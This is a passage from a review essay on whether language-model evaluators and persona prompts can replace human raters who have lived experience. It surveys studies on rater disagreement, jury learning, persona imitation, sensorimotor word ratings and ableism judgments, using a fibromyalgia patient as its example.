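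Munir and colleagues checked whether raters disagreed because they were careless. Raters who had the conversation did not write significantly shorter explanations or spend significantly less time on each post, as careless raters would have. But a careful rater can still be wrong, and both Prabhakaran and colleagues and Aroyo and colleagues say that researchers still need better ways to separate disagreement worth keeping from error.

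### Choosing a jury

A developer who keeps the disagreement still has to give each comment or reply a single label. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, offer a way to make the choice of whose ratings count explicit. It works in four steps:

1. A model learns, from the raters' past ratings, to predict how each individual rater would judge a new text.
2. The developer describes a jury, for example twelve people of whom six are women and four are Black.
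3. The software repeatedly draws juries that fit this description from the pool of raters, and averages the predicted ratings of each jury.
4. The verdict is the median of these averages, so a few badly predicted jurors have little effect.

The developer can also change the jury to suit the text, for instance by adding LGBTQ jurors when a comment is about LGBTQ people. The software can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. In an invented example, toxicity runs from 0 to 4, anything above 1 counts as toxic, and the model predicts an average score of 0.8 from men and 1.5 from women. A jury of nine men and three women would average 0.975, so the comment stays up. Replacing one man with a woman raises the average to 1.03, and the comment is removed. A verdict that depends on one seat should probably go to a human moderator.

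Gordon and colleagues trained their model on ratings of 107,620 comments collected for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. An ordinary model, which predicts the same score for every rater, was off by 0.90 points on average, and by 1.12 points for Black raters. A version that used only each rater's demographic groups was off by 0.81. The full version, which also used each person's own ratings, was off by 0.61, and by 0.65 for Black raters. A person's past judgments improved the predictions more than demographic labels did, which fits the low agreement within groups in DICES.

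When 18 online moderators designed juries, they included far more non-white and non-binary people than the original pool of raters had. Their juries changed 14% of the verdicts. This shows that the choice of jurors matters, but not that the new verdicts were better.

A company could reserve jury seats for people with fibromyalgia if it had recorded who had the illness and collected enough of their ratings. These jurors would never see the replies they were judging. The software would predict their reactions, and it might be wrong if none of them had rated anything similar. They would also have no say in how many seats they got unless the company let them help choose the jury, as an online community does in an example by Gordon and colleagues.

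### What it costs the raters

People who draw on painful experience to rate text may suffer for it. Arzberger and colleagues interviewed five of their participants. A man of white and Black Caribbean descent said the task had brought back emotional childhood memories of trying to fit in. A white woman felt guilty about her advantages, and another hesitated to share intimate information until she was sure the recruitment platform would keep it private.

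Some of the 30 raters wrote only a word or two when asked to reflect. Arzberger and colleagues interpret this as a decision to hold back, though people who earn £9 an hour from short online tasks may have been hurrying. If some raters do hold back because the subject is painful, the company will miss the experiences it hoped to learn from.

In Munir and colleagues' study, several people told the language model about discrimination, insecure immigration status or religious hostility, and then had to read posts written to sound plausibly hateful. The researchers limited the conversation to five answers and say they did not press people who gave little detail on sensitive subjects. But the model had instructions to ask for a specific memory whenever a reply was twelve words or fewer, so someone who answered briefly to avoid a painful memory would still be asked for one.

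The conversation and the steps around it added about eleven minutes to the session. Munir and colleagues suggest that a platform could hold the conversation once and reuse what each person said for later tasks, so people wouldn't have to repeat their stories. But the platform would then store a description of someone's illness, immigration history or sexuality. Arzberger and colleagues warn that a few such details can identify a person even without a name.

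Neither study measured distress during the task or afterwards, so nobody knows how common or lasting it is. The burden would probably be heaviest in the work that most needs lived experience. A woman with fibromyalgia may be glad to be asked to rate two replies, but if she rates two hundred a week, she will spend her working hours reading about her own illness. Her employer should at least pay for the extra time and let her skip a conversation without giving a reason.

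## Whether models can imitate people with the experience

Asking people to read about their own illness all day is expensive and may distress them, so some researchers and companies use persona prompting, which means telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person. For example, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, told models to answer as "a 25-year-old Caucasian male" when judging whether film reviews were positive or negative. They also told the models to think step by step in character and to give a label and the words in the review that led to it. A developer could tell a model in the same way to choose between the two replies as a woman who has had fibromyalgia for six years.

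Researchers can compare a model's imitation with one real person's rating or with the full spread of ratings from a group. Both are harder to match than the group averages that Amin and colleagues' models estimated.

### One person's rating and a group's spread

When researchers average many ratings, individual quirks largely cancel out. A model has to capture those quirks to predict one person's ratings, and it has to correctly estimate the share of people at each point on the scale to predict the spread of a group's ratings.

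*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives an example in which four men and four women rated how offensive a Reddit comment was on a scale from 1 to 5. The comment attacked laws about what women may do with their bodies. The men gave it 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the women gave it 1, 1, 3 and 5, so both groups averaged 2.5. A model that answered 2.5 for women would match their average exactly but be wrong by at least 1.5 points about three of the four women.

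To compare two spreads, Occhipinti and colleagues count how far ratings would have to move along the scale to turn one spread into the other. Turning the men's ratings into the women's means moving two ratings down one step and one rating up two steps, which is four steps for four people, or one step each. The largest possible distance on a five-point scale is four steps each, so the similarity score is:

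s = 1 − (average steps moved) / 4 = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75

When the researchers told a large Llama model to answer as a woman, it put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" and almost none on the top two ratings. The similarity between its ratings and the women's was 0.67, so in this case the men's ratings were closer to the women's than the model's were. Eight people are too few to prove anything about men and women, but the example shows that a model with a good average can still imitate a group badly in a particular case.

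### Answers that sound like an outsider's

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) studied open-ended answers from 3,200 Americans and four models released by 2023. Some people answered as members of one of 16 groups, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. The prompt told each model to speak from the perspective of a group member living in America. The researchers used six measures of similarity to check whether the models' answers were closer to the members' or to the imitators'.

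When asked what it is like to belong to a group, the models gave answers significantly closer to the imitators' in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. For example, when asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 explained that it could not fully see "the images of crowds at the border". A sighted person imagining blindness might well start with what they couldn't see, though a blind person with opinions about immigration has little reason to.

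Wang and colleagues think the cause is that online text rarely records who wrote it. A sentence that contains the words "blind person" may well come from someone who can see. Names are more often attached to what people write themselves. Using a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of "a Black man" brought most models' answers closer to those of group members. This would not work for fibromyalgia, because no name suggests that someone has it.

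The models' answers also varied less than people's, which the researchers call flattening. When they sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three. Models answering as non-binary people kept describing how others ignore their pronouns, while one real participant, who uses both "he" and "they", found the subject of pronouns complicated. When the researchers raised GPT-4's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, its answers turned into nonsense before they became as varied as people's.

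Later training as an assistant is a likelier cause of flattening than the initial training on text, which Wang and colleagues blame because it rewards models for producing likely words. A model does best in that initial training when it gives each continuation the probability with which it really occurs, so if 30% of people say something unusual, the model should say it 30% of the time. Occhipinti and colleagues measured how evenly models spread their probability over five ratings, with 1 for perfectly even and 0 for complete certainty. Raw models averaged 0.92 and the assistant versions averaged 0.27.

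The result most relevant to AI evaluators is reassuring. When Wang and colleagues asked models whether comments were toxic, the assigned identity made little difference, and they did not find that the models sounded like outsiders. Describing a person's life and rating a text may be different problems, so any case against using personas as raters needs evidence from studies of ratings.

### How little a description reveals

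In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) tested how well personal descriptions predict people's ratings. They took ten collections of ratings, on matters such as toxicity, politeness and irony, and tried to predict each rating from the text and from what the original researchers had recorded about the rater. These records usually covered age, gender and similar facts, and sometimes attitudes or habits. The descriptions never explained more than 10.6% of the variation in ratings, whereas personal descriptions explained about 72% of the variation in how people voted in the 2012 American presidential election.

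A typical error is proportional to the square root of the share of variation left unexplained. A description that explains 10% of the variation therefore makes a typical error only about 5% smaller (√0.9 ≈ 0.95), while one that explains 72% cuts it by almost half (√0.28 ≈ 0.53). In the ten collections, the text and the recorded facts about the rater together left between about a quarter and 70% of the variation unexplained. Hu and Collier mention lived experience as one possible source of this variation, but carelessness would also produce it.

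Persona prompting, which gives a model a description of a person, improved the models' predictions only slightly, and it made GPT-4 a little worse at predicting judgments of toxicity. But on survey questions where the descriptions did help predict people's answers, a large model captured 81% of what a statistical model trained on the real answers could. Models can therefore use a description when it contains relevant information.

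Prompting might still fail where training would succeed. To find out, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a small Llama 3 model on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. Some versions of the model saw only the text, while others also saw the rater's age, gender, race and education, or an arbitrary number that identified the rater. The researchers tested the models in two ways:

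- On new texts rated by people the model already knew, the demographic facts helped a little and the identifying number helped much more. Adding the facts to the number brought no further gain.
- On ratings by people the model had never seen, neither the facts nor the number made a noticeable difference.

These results seem to conflict, since facts that helped with known raters should have helped with new ones too. Orlikowski and colleagues resolved this by showing that the gains came from raters with a unique description, such as the only Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree. The model had used the description to identify her, as it would have used an ID number. Descriptions shared by many raters brought no consistent gain.

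Jury learning also relies on the advantage of past ratings over demographic labels. If a woman with fibromyalgia has rated enough replies, a model can learn her rating habits, including any that come from her illness, without anyone having to identify them. If a patient hasn't rated any replies, her demographic traits would help the model very little. The study doesn't show how much a diagnosis would help, because the model never received one.

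### Whom naming a group helps and hurts

Developers might settle for matching a group instead of each individual. In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested nine models on Reddit comments and work emails. When the prompt named no group, the models' ratings were closer to those of White raters than to those of Black or Asian raters. Naming a group helped GPT-3.5 predict what Asian raters found offensive, but it made both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worse at predicting what Black raters found polite. Some models also refused more often when the prompt mentioned Black people, which suggests that safety training interfered.

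Occhipinti and colleagues examined this more thoroughly by testing 23 open-weight models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, on offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. They compared the spread of the models' ratings with the spread of real groups' ratings. For 11 models, they had both a raw version and a version trained as an assistant.

When no group was named, the models matched White and college-educated raters best. Part of this gap is an artefact of having about six ratings per text, since a minority group's spread may then consist of one or two ratings, which no model could match well. When the researchers compared groups with equal numbers of ratings, the gaps shrank, but for the assistant versions the groups stayed in the same order.

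Naming a group helped ten of the 11 raw models match that group. Among the 12 assistant versions, it helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two, so the average effect was close to zero. Assistants told to answer as a man, a White person or a college graduate came slightly closer to those groups, while those told to answer as a Black person, an Asian person or a woman moved further away. The harm was greatest on offensiveness, where similarity fell by 0.074 for Black raters and by 0.087 for Black women. Moving about a third of the model's probability one step in the wrong direction would produce a fall of 0.087. Larger models matched people better overall but gained no more than smaller ones from being told whom to imitate.

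The next table shows how much each group's average rating differed from the overall average, and how much naming the group changed the assistants' ratings. The scale runs from 0 to 1, so one step on the original five-point scale is 0.25.

| Group named | Offensiveness: real difference | Offensiveness: model's shift | Politeness: real difference | Politeness: model's shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.051 |
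| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.020 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | +0.001 | +0.009 |

Women rated the comments almost exactly as everyone else did, but the models gave higher offensiveness ratings when told to answer as a woman. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the prompt triggers a stereotype about who takes offence. Black raters did find the comments more offensive than the average rater did, and the models exaggerated that difference by about half.

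An improved score can be just as misleading. The models rated emails as much less polite than people did, so anything that raised their ratings brought those ratings closer to every group's. Naming a group usually raised them, but only five of the 11 groups really differed in the direction the ratings moved.

The four studies of ratings in this section and the correction method described below all draw at least partly on POPQUORN, a collection of Americans' ratings of Reddit comments and emails. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each had used different raters.

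### Personas that mostly agree

Using different data, Yang and colleagues had three models label 500 posts as normal, offensive or hate speech and choose the words that justified each label. The models did this with no persona and with each of 21 personas, such as a Muslim, a 15-year-old or a person who is not lonely. Eleven of the personas made Mistral-Medium's labels significantly more accurate, while 16 made Qwen3-32B's significantly worse. No persona significantly improved any model's choice of justifying words.

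Even Mistral-Medium's gains probably did not come from reading the posts as the people it was imitating would. Its three best personas were an atheist, a White person and someone who is not lonely, and these did best whether the posts were about race or religion. All the models tended to judge posts more hateful than people had, and the most successful personas just reduced this tendency.

When a persona did change a verdict, the reasoning could be crude. One example was a post saying that white South Africans manage to look corporate in their swimming costumes. GPT-OSS-120B called the post offensive when playing a person with no formal education, and wrote "I ain't never been to school much". When playing someone with higher education, it wrote about power dynamics and called the post hate speech. When playing a right-wing person, it called the post normal.

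On two less sensitive tasks, Yang and colleagues could compare personas with real groups defined by age and ethnicity. The personas did not significantly improve the match with the groups they were meant to represent. Twelve personas also agreed with each other almost completely, with scores between 0.84 and 0.98.

*The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing lived experience. Three Muslims or immigrants in Britain and three researchers with a Western background had rated tweets about Brexit and immigration. Agreement among the six was 0.35, but among a Llama 2 model's imitations of such people it was between 0.58 and 0.81, depending on the model's temperature setting. The ratings from the model's "male Muslim migrant" persona were most similar to those of two of the Western researchers. Llama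 2 is old and weak, and three people cannot represent all migrants, so this result is best treated as a reason to check whom a persona resembles.

### What a high agreement score hides

Stronger models without personas might already judge much as people do. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on ten questions that 11,143 people had answered about hateful comments, ranging from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. The researchers used the answers to rank the comments by hatefulness, and the models' ranking closely matched the human one, with a correlation of 0.916.

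To see what this figure left out, they used a Rasch model, a method from educational testing that separates the difficulty of an exam question from the strictness of the examiner. Here it gives the odds that a rater chooses one answer over the next milder one:

log(odds) = θ − δ − α − τ

θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how much it takes for people to say yes to this question, and τ is the size of the step between the two answers. α is the rater's own threshold. Raters with a high α need more convincing before they call something hateful.

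Overall, all nine models had a lower threshold than the typical person for rating a comment as hateful. They applied the label "hate speech" especially readily, but most had a high threshold for rating a comment as dehumanising or as calling for violence, apparently because they interpreted those questions more literally. Their thresholds were also lower for comments about Muslims, and generally higher for comments about gay people, than their other ratings would predict.

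Reversing the order of the questions significantly changed the thresholds of the four least capable models. For GPT-OSS-120B, the change would lower a 50% chance of choosing the more hateful of two answers to about 35%. Across a wider set of 33 models, more capable ones flagged comments less readily, so some of these differences may shrink as models improve.

A platform that removes every comment above a fixed score would treat some groups differently because of such thresholds, even if the models ranked comments almost correctly. Similarly, an AI evaluator could rank most medical replies as patients would but consistently rate replies to people with one illness too highly. If few test cases involved that illness, this error would barely affect the overall correlation.

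### Using human ratings to correct a model

Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, propose to keep the model's cheap ratings and use a limited number of human ones to correct them. The method has five steps:

1. A model rates every text.
2. People from different groups rate a small random sample.
3. A second, simpler program learns from these ratings for which groups the model's errors are largest.
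4. The researchers collect more ratings from those groups, and update the program after each batch.
5. They use the errors they have found to correct the model's average for each group.

In simplified form, the corrected estimate for a group is:

estimate = average of [M + (c / π) × (H − M)]

M is the model's rating and H is the human rating. The variable c is 1 if the researchers collected H and 0 if they did not, and π is the probability of collecting it. A rating with a one-in-five chance of selection counts five times because it represents itself and four others that nobody collected. This weighting keeps the extra attention to some groups from distorting the result.

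Mehrotra and colleagues tried this on about 200 of 1,000 offensiveness ratings. GPT-5.2 was least accurate about people aged 50 and over.

| Method | Error for people aged 50+ (percentage points) | Average error, three age groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with no persona | 27.90 | 20.11 |
| GPT-5.2 with a persona | 28.40 | 19.68 |
| GPT-5.2 corrected with a random sample of human ratings | 5.64 | 3.86 |
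| GPT-5.2 corrected with more ratings from groups it misjudges | 5.24 | 6.04 |

Nearly all the improvement came from correcting the model with human ratings. Choosing raters carefully instead of at random made little further difference for older people and increased the errors for both younger groups, which raised the average error. On politeness, careful selection helped older people more, with an error of 11.23 points compared with 13.63 for the random sample. Mehrotra and colleagues recommend their method for cases where the worst-served group matters most, not as a way to improve every estimate.

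The program also cannot distinguish between a model being wrong about a group and the group's members disagreeing with each other. If the members simply disagree, further ratings would reveal little about the model. The method also requires the most work from the people about whom models are least accurate, so Mehrotra and colleagues think these people's pay should reflect the extra work.

A company could apply this to illness by recording which raters have fibromyalgia. It would then need fewer patients, but it would still need some, as with Huang and colleagues' method for surveys.

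### What the failures are evidence of

Lack of experience alone cannot explain why models imitate some groups better than others, because models lack every group's experience equally. Defenders of the experience view might say they would expect these results, since a model that has never been ill or faced racism has no experience to draw on when it imitates someone who has. But no model has been a White college graduate either, and models matched White and college-educated raters best. Lack of experience alone also cannot explain why a raw model and its assistant version respond differently to the same persona.

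Defenders can answer that when little has been written about a group, or outsiders have written most of it, the group's members can rely on their own experience, while a model has only the text. If so, a lack of experience makes poor text more harmful, but better text could still solve the problem.

Three other explanations have some evidence. The first is that the descriptions are too thin. Hu and Collier's figures support this, as does the failure of Orlikowski and colleagues' trained model with new raters. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, add that the data used to write personas often leave out people's subjective qualities, and that having a model write the personas introduces further biases. Thin descriptions would also limit a human imitator. Even the long-standing couples in Eyal and colleagues' study predicted few of each other's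 answers exactly, so failing to predict an individual doesn't by itself show that the predictor lacks experience.

The second explanation is skewed training text, and Wang and colleagues' result with names supports it. The third is later training as an assistant. Occhipinti and colleagues' figures suggest that this explains part of the problem. Black raters scored comments 0.070 higher for offensiveness than White raters did. Raw models produced a difference of 0.075 between the two personas, close to the human difference, while the assistant versions produced 0.106. On politeness, Black raters' scores were 0.029 higher than White raters', but both kinds of model got the direction wrong, so assistant training cannot be the cause of that mistake.

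An experiment could separate these explanations. Several hundred people with fibromyalgia would rate replies to patients. Other patients, healthy people and models would then try to predict each rater's ratings, first from their age and diagnosis, then from their own account of their illness, and finally from some of their earlier ratings. The models would include raw and assistant versions, and one trained further on patients' writing.

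| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Everyone predicts badly from age and diagnosis, and well from her account | The descriptions were too thin |
| Extra training on patients' own writing closes the model's gap | The original training text was skewed |
| Raw models predict better than assistant versions | Later training did the damage |
| Other patients predict better than healthy people and every model, even with her full account and past ratings | Experience supplies something the models lack |

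If other patients predicted no better than healthy people, experience would give them no advantage that a model could lack. This is a real possibility, because in Hodges's study of new mothers, women with a similar experience were no more accurate than others. Even the last result in the table would not show whether patients had an ability that no text could teach or had only learned facts about the illness that nobody had written down yet.

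## What written language leaves out of bodily experience

A model can learn about an illness only from what people have put into words, and people seldom describe what they take for granted, such as which muscles they use to get out of a chair. Psychologists have asked people to rate how strongly they connect words with their senses and bodies. Researchers can ask a model for the same ratings and see where they differ from people's.

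### How people and models rate a word

Many of these studies use the Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms, for which, according to *Words that make SENSE* (2026), 3,500 people rated 39,707 English words. For a word such as "flower", raters give separate scores from 0 to 5 for how much they experience a flower by seeing, hearing, touching, tasting and smelling, and through interoception, the sense of what is happening inside the body. Other questions ask how much they experience it through actions of the legs, arms, mouth, head or torso. Every list of words rated for the senses begins with the same five clear examples, including "hungry". The researchers then average the ratings for each word.

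Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with those of four models from 2023. They also used the Glasgow Norms, a second collection of ratings that covers more general qualities, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. At first the models replied that they had no body and could not experience anything, so the researchers changed "you" to "human beings" in the questions. People therefore reported their own experience, while the models estimated what people experience, so a model could get every rating right without having felt anything.

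### What the models got right and wrong

GPT-4's ratings of the pleasantness of words correlated at 0.93 with people's. The correlation was 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm actions. Xu and colleagues also checked whether a model agreed with individual people about as well as those people agreed with each other.

| Kind of question | Example for "flower" | GPT-4 did as well as people | The other three models did as well as people |
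|---|---|---|---|
| General qualities | How exciting is it? | 7 of 7 questions | 9 of 21 comparisons |
| Senses | How much do people experience it by smelling? | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Actions | How much do people experience it with the torso? | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

On ratings for interoception, the sense closest to pain, GPT-3.5 fell short of human agreement by 1.84 standard deviations, but GPT-4 fell short by only 0.11. That is a large improvement, though the standard is lenient. Individuals' ratings are erratic, so a model that estimates the average well should agree with a person better than another person does. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, used a harder test, comparing averages from groups of ten people. GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o came close to people's ratings of 3,611 words, but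 not as close as one group of people came to another. The models also tended to connect words with too many senses.

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on actions. People may write less about how they move than about what they see, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. More writing about movement would help if the first explanation is right, but might not if the second is.

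Training on images seemed to help. GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text, improved most over GPT-3.5 on the questions most related to vision. How closely a question related to vision explained about 70% of the variation in improvement, compared with 26% for Google's two models. Ratings of touch improved too, perhaps because a picture of velvet gives some idea of how it feels. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than its training on images. Lee and colleagues compared two models that they thought were closer in size, and found that GPT-4o, which also handles sound and video, did no better than GPT-4. Photographs may also show no sign of some conditions, such as fibromyalgia.

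Developers can also train a model directly on people's ratings. Wu, Conde and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (2026). They measured whether words that people rate similarly, such as "pasta" and "noodles", also get similar ratings from the model. Training raised the agreement from 0.19 to 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 for English words, so the model had not just memorised a list. But when the researchers put the training material in a question-and-answer format, the model's ratings hardly improved. An evaluator trained to rate words may therefore be no better at judging replies. The training also works only because people with bodies supplied the ratings.

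### What comes to mind without a prompt

Newer models rate words well when told which qualities to rate. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One task was to rate 751 nouns on 14 qualities, such as emotion, touch and movement. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, compared with about 0.89 between groups of people. Larger models did better.

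The models did much worse when they had to list their own associations with a word. Given the word "art", a person might think of a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. Chlapanis and colleagues gave the models 293 abstract nouns, asked for four associations with each, and sorted the answers into four types: senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social life, and purely verbal associations. The models gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer emotions and internal states. They also gave each type of association in response to different words than people did. No model's answers had a correlation above 0.37 with people's, while the answers of two groups of people had a correlation of about 0.97. Larger models did not do reliably better.

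The people in this experiment had responded to German words and the models to English translations, which might explain part of the gap. The difference in language cannot explain all of it, because a second experiment with different words and categories gave a similar result (0.33 against 0.91). Chlapanis and colleagues think the cause is training on text, and doubt that more such training will help. Later training as an assistant may also contribute, since a chatbot trained to be informative might answer a request for associations with a definition.

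A rubric item on whether a reply takes account of exhaustion resembles the rating task, because someone has already named the quality and the AI evaluator only has to assess it. If the rubric only calls for choosing the better reply overall, the evaluator has to think of exhaustion itself. These experiments used single words, so they don't show that evaluators overlook exhaustion in patients' messages, but they suggest that developers should name the bodily matters they care about in their rubrics.

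A model can also give a humanlike score while being wrong about the body. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) used 347 photographs that more than 500 people had rated for beauty. These people had also reported their emotions and where in the body they felt something. Three models that were among the most advanced in June 2025 answered the same questions. Their beauty scores were higher than people's by a fairly constant amount, but were still closer to a typical person's scores than two people's scores were to each other. The models also mostly linked beauty to the same emotions as people did, such as joy and admiration.

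The models were wrong about where people feel beauty. The more beautiful people found a picture, the more they felt in the upper abdomen, and no other part of the body showed a clear link. Most versions of the models did not show this link, and their outputs instead indicated less feeling in the hands and feet for beautiful pictures. Models may do better with pain, which is very different from looking at a photograph. People may be vague about where they feel beauty, but patients are often much more definite about where it hurts, and they write about it.

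### Metaphors of the body

Patients often describe pain in metaphors, calling it burning or stabbing. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues, 2025) tested how well three GPT models rate metaphors, using 687 examples in Italian and English. Some of the Italian metaphors rest on a mental likeness, such as "Parents are shields", and others on a physical one, such as "Some singers are nightingales". GPT-4o's familiarity ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with people's for the mental metaphors and 0.60 for the physical ones.

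Mangiaterra and colleagues suggest that a lack of perceptual experience limits the models. The evidence is thin. The study used only 62 metaphors of each kind, and a difference this large would arise by chance between 5% and 10% of the time. GPT-4o also did slightly worse on metaphors about body parts ("Those biceps are stones") than on those about objects ("That house is a jewel"), at 0.65 against 0.71, but with only 32 of each, that difference could easily be due to chance. It did better on metaphors of motion, such as "His thoughts were a pendulum", than on metaphors of sound, although movement was the weakest area in Xu and colleagues' study.

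Familiarity is also an indirect test, because it concerns how often people come across an expression. Someone who has never had a migraine can know that "a splitting headache" is a common phrase. A more direct question is how easily a metaphor brings a picture to mind. GPT-4o's answers to this question correlated with people's at 0.65 in Italian but only 0.37 in English. In one of the Italian studies, people's answers helped predict readers' brain responses to the metaphors, but the models' answers did not.

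### What people born blind know about appearance

People blind from birth show how much someone can learn about an experience without having it. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 people blind from birth and a group of sighted people to sort the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The two groups' piles were very similar for shape (a correlation of 0.81) and texture (0.77), but much less so for colour (0.35).

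Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. If they mainly remembered what sighted people told them, they should have done best on colour, which sighted people found easiest to put into words, but they did not. Someone who knows that a bat is a flying mammal can infer that it has fur and is shaped like a bird. But knowing that a flamingo is a bird isn't enough to work out that it is pink. Inference also misses details. For example, only the sighted group put hippos, rhinos, elephants and pigs together as having similar skin.

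*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) compared blind people with a version of GPT-4 that had learned only from text. The researchers asked both, along with sighted people, how many colours various objects are likely to have. Blind people reasoned that a fairy-tale book has many colours because it has to hold a child's attention, and that an instruction manual needs few. GPT-4 began its explanation for the manual with "Most I've seen", although it had never seen one. On average, a blind person's answers correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted group, and a sighted person's at 0.72. GPT-4's answers correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people.

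GPT-4, by contrast, is strong on isolated facts. In earlier research that Hauptman and colleagues describe, only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, whereas GPT-4 correctly identifies the axolotl, a kind of salamander, as pink. A model has processed so much text that it can pick up facts few people could infer, such as that exercise leaves some patients in bed for days.

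Blind people can also judge how much others rely on sight. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025) asked 17 people who had been blind from birth or early childhood and 17 sighted people to rate 100 Dutch nouns on the six senses. As Xu and colleagues did with the models, they asked what "people" experience, not what "you" experience. The blind group rated vision 4.09 out of 5 on average and the sighted group 4.36, a difference that could be due to chance. The blind group gave higher ratings for touch (3.35 against 2.74), so their own experience still affected their answers.

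Blind people are only a partial guide to what a model can learn, because they have bodies and four other senses. They can stroke a cat and use that to imagine the fur of an animal they have never touched. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, a 2025 study, found that blind people used gestures to represent animals less often than sighted people did, but found no such difference for objects they could handle, such as a banana. A model has no sense of touch. Even a perfect score on any of these tests would not show that it knew what an experience is like, since Mary could have answered every question about colour correctly before she left her room.

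### Judging a reply about pain

None of these studies reports separately on words for pain, hunger or fatigue. The questions about interoception come nearest, but they cover emotions as well as physical sensations, so a model could score well on words like "sadness" and badly on words like "nausea". The human ratings are also limited, because most of the people who supplied them presumably had no chronic illness. A model that matched their ratings perfectly would have learned what "fatigue" means to someone tired after work, but the woman with fibromyalgia may mean an exhaustion that sleep does not relieve.

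To choose between Reply A and Reply B, the evaluator has to take into account that exercise makes some patients worse and that a list of standard treatments can sound like disbelief. Patients can describe both in words. The evaluator doesn't have to rate how strongly people feel "exercise" in the torso, so a small error in rating words would probably not affect its choice.

The gap is more likely to matter when the problem with a reply is a movement that nobody mentions. Suppose a third reply advises the woman to give up exercise for a while and do only light housework, such as hanging out the washing. That means standing, bending repeatedly to a basket, and holding both arms above the shoulders. Most human raters would know this from having done it, whether or not they had ever been ill. An AI evaluator could probably list the movements correctly if asked, but it might not think of them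 when scoring the reply for safety and empathy.

Researchers could test this by adding such suggestions to otherwise good replies and having AI evaluators, healthy people and patients score them. The AI evaluators would score the replies twice, first with an ordinary rubric and then with one that tells them to consider what each suggestion requires the body to do. If they noticed the problem only with the second rubric, developers could correct the oversight by adding a line to the prompt. If they missed it both times but healthy people noticed it, having a body would give human raters an advantage that the second rubric had not removed. If only the patients noticed it, developers would need raters who had lived with the illness.

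## AI judgments compared with those of people who live with the harm

Several studies have compared AI systems' judgments of comments or replies with those of people who live with the harm such text can do. When the two disagree, the AI system may have lacked information that someone could add to its prompt or rubric, or it may have lacked something that only experience provides. Researchers could test which by supplying the information in words and seeing whether the disagreement disappears. Few have done so, but the details of the studies often suggest what the result would be.

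### Remarks about disability

For *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) collected 200 online comments, of which 175 were ableist, meaning they demeaned or stereotyped disabled people. The researchers asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people to rate up to ten comments each for toxicity and ableism, from 1 to 10. Four language models of the time rated all 200.

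| Average score | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of other comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.21 |

GPT-4 and Llama came closer to disabled people's average rating of ableism than non-disabled people did. All the human raters received written definitions of toxicity and ableism, while the models received none. The non-disabled raters were still further from that average, despite having the definitions and sharing the general human experience of having a body.

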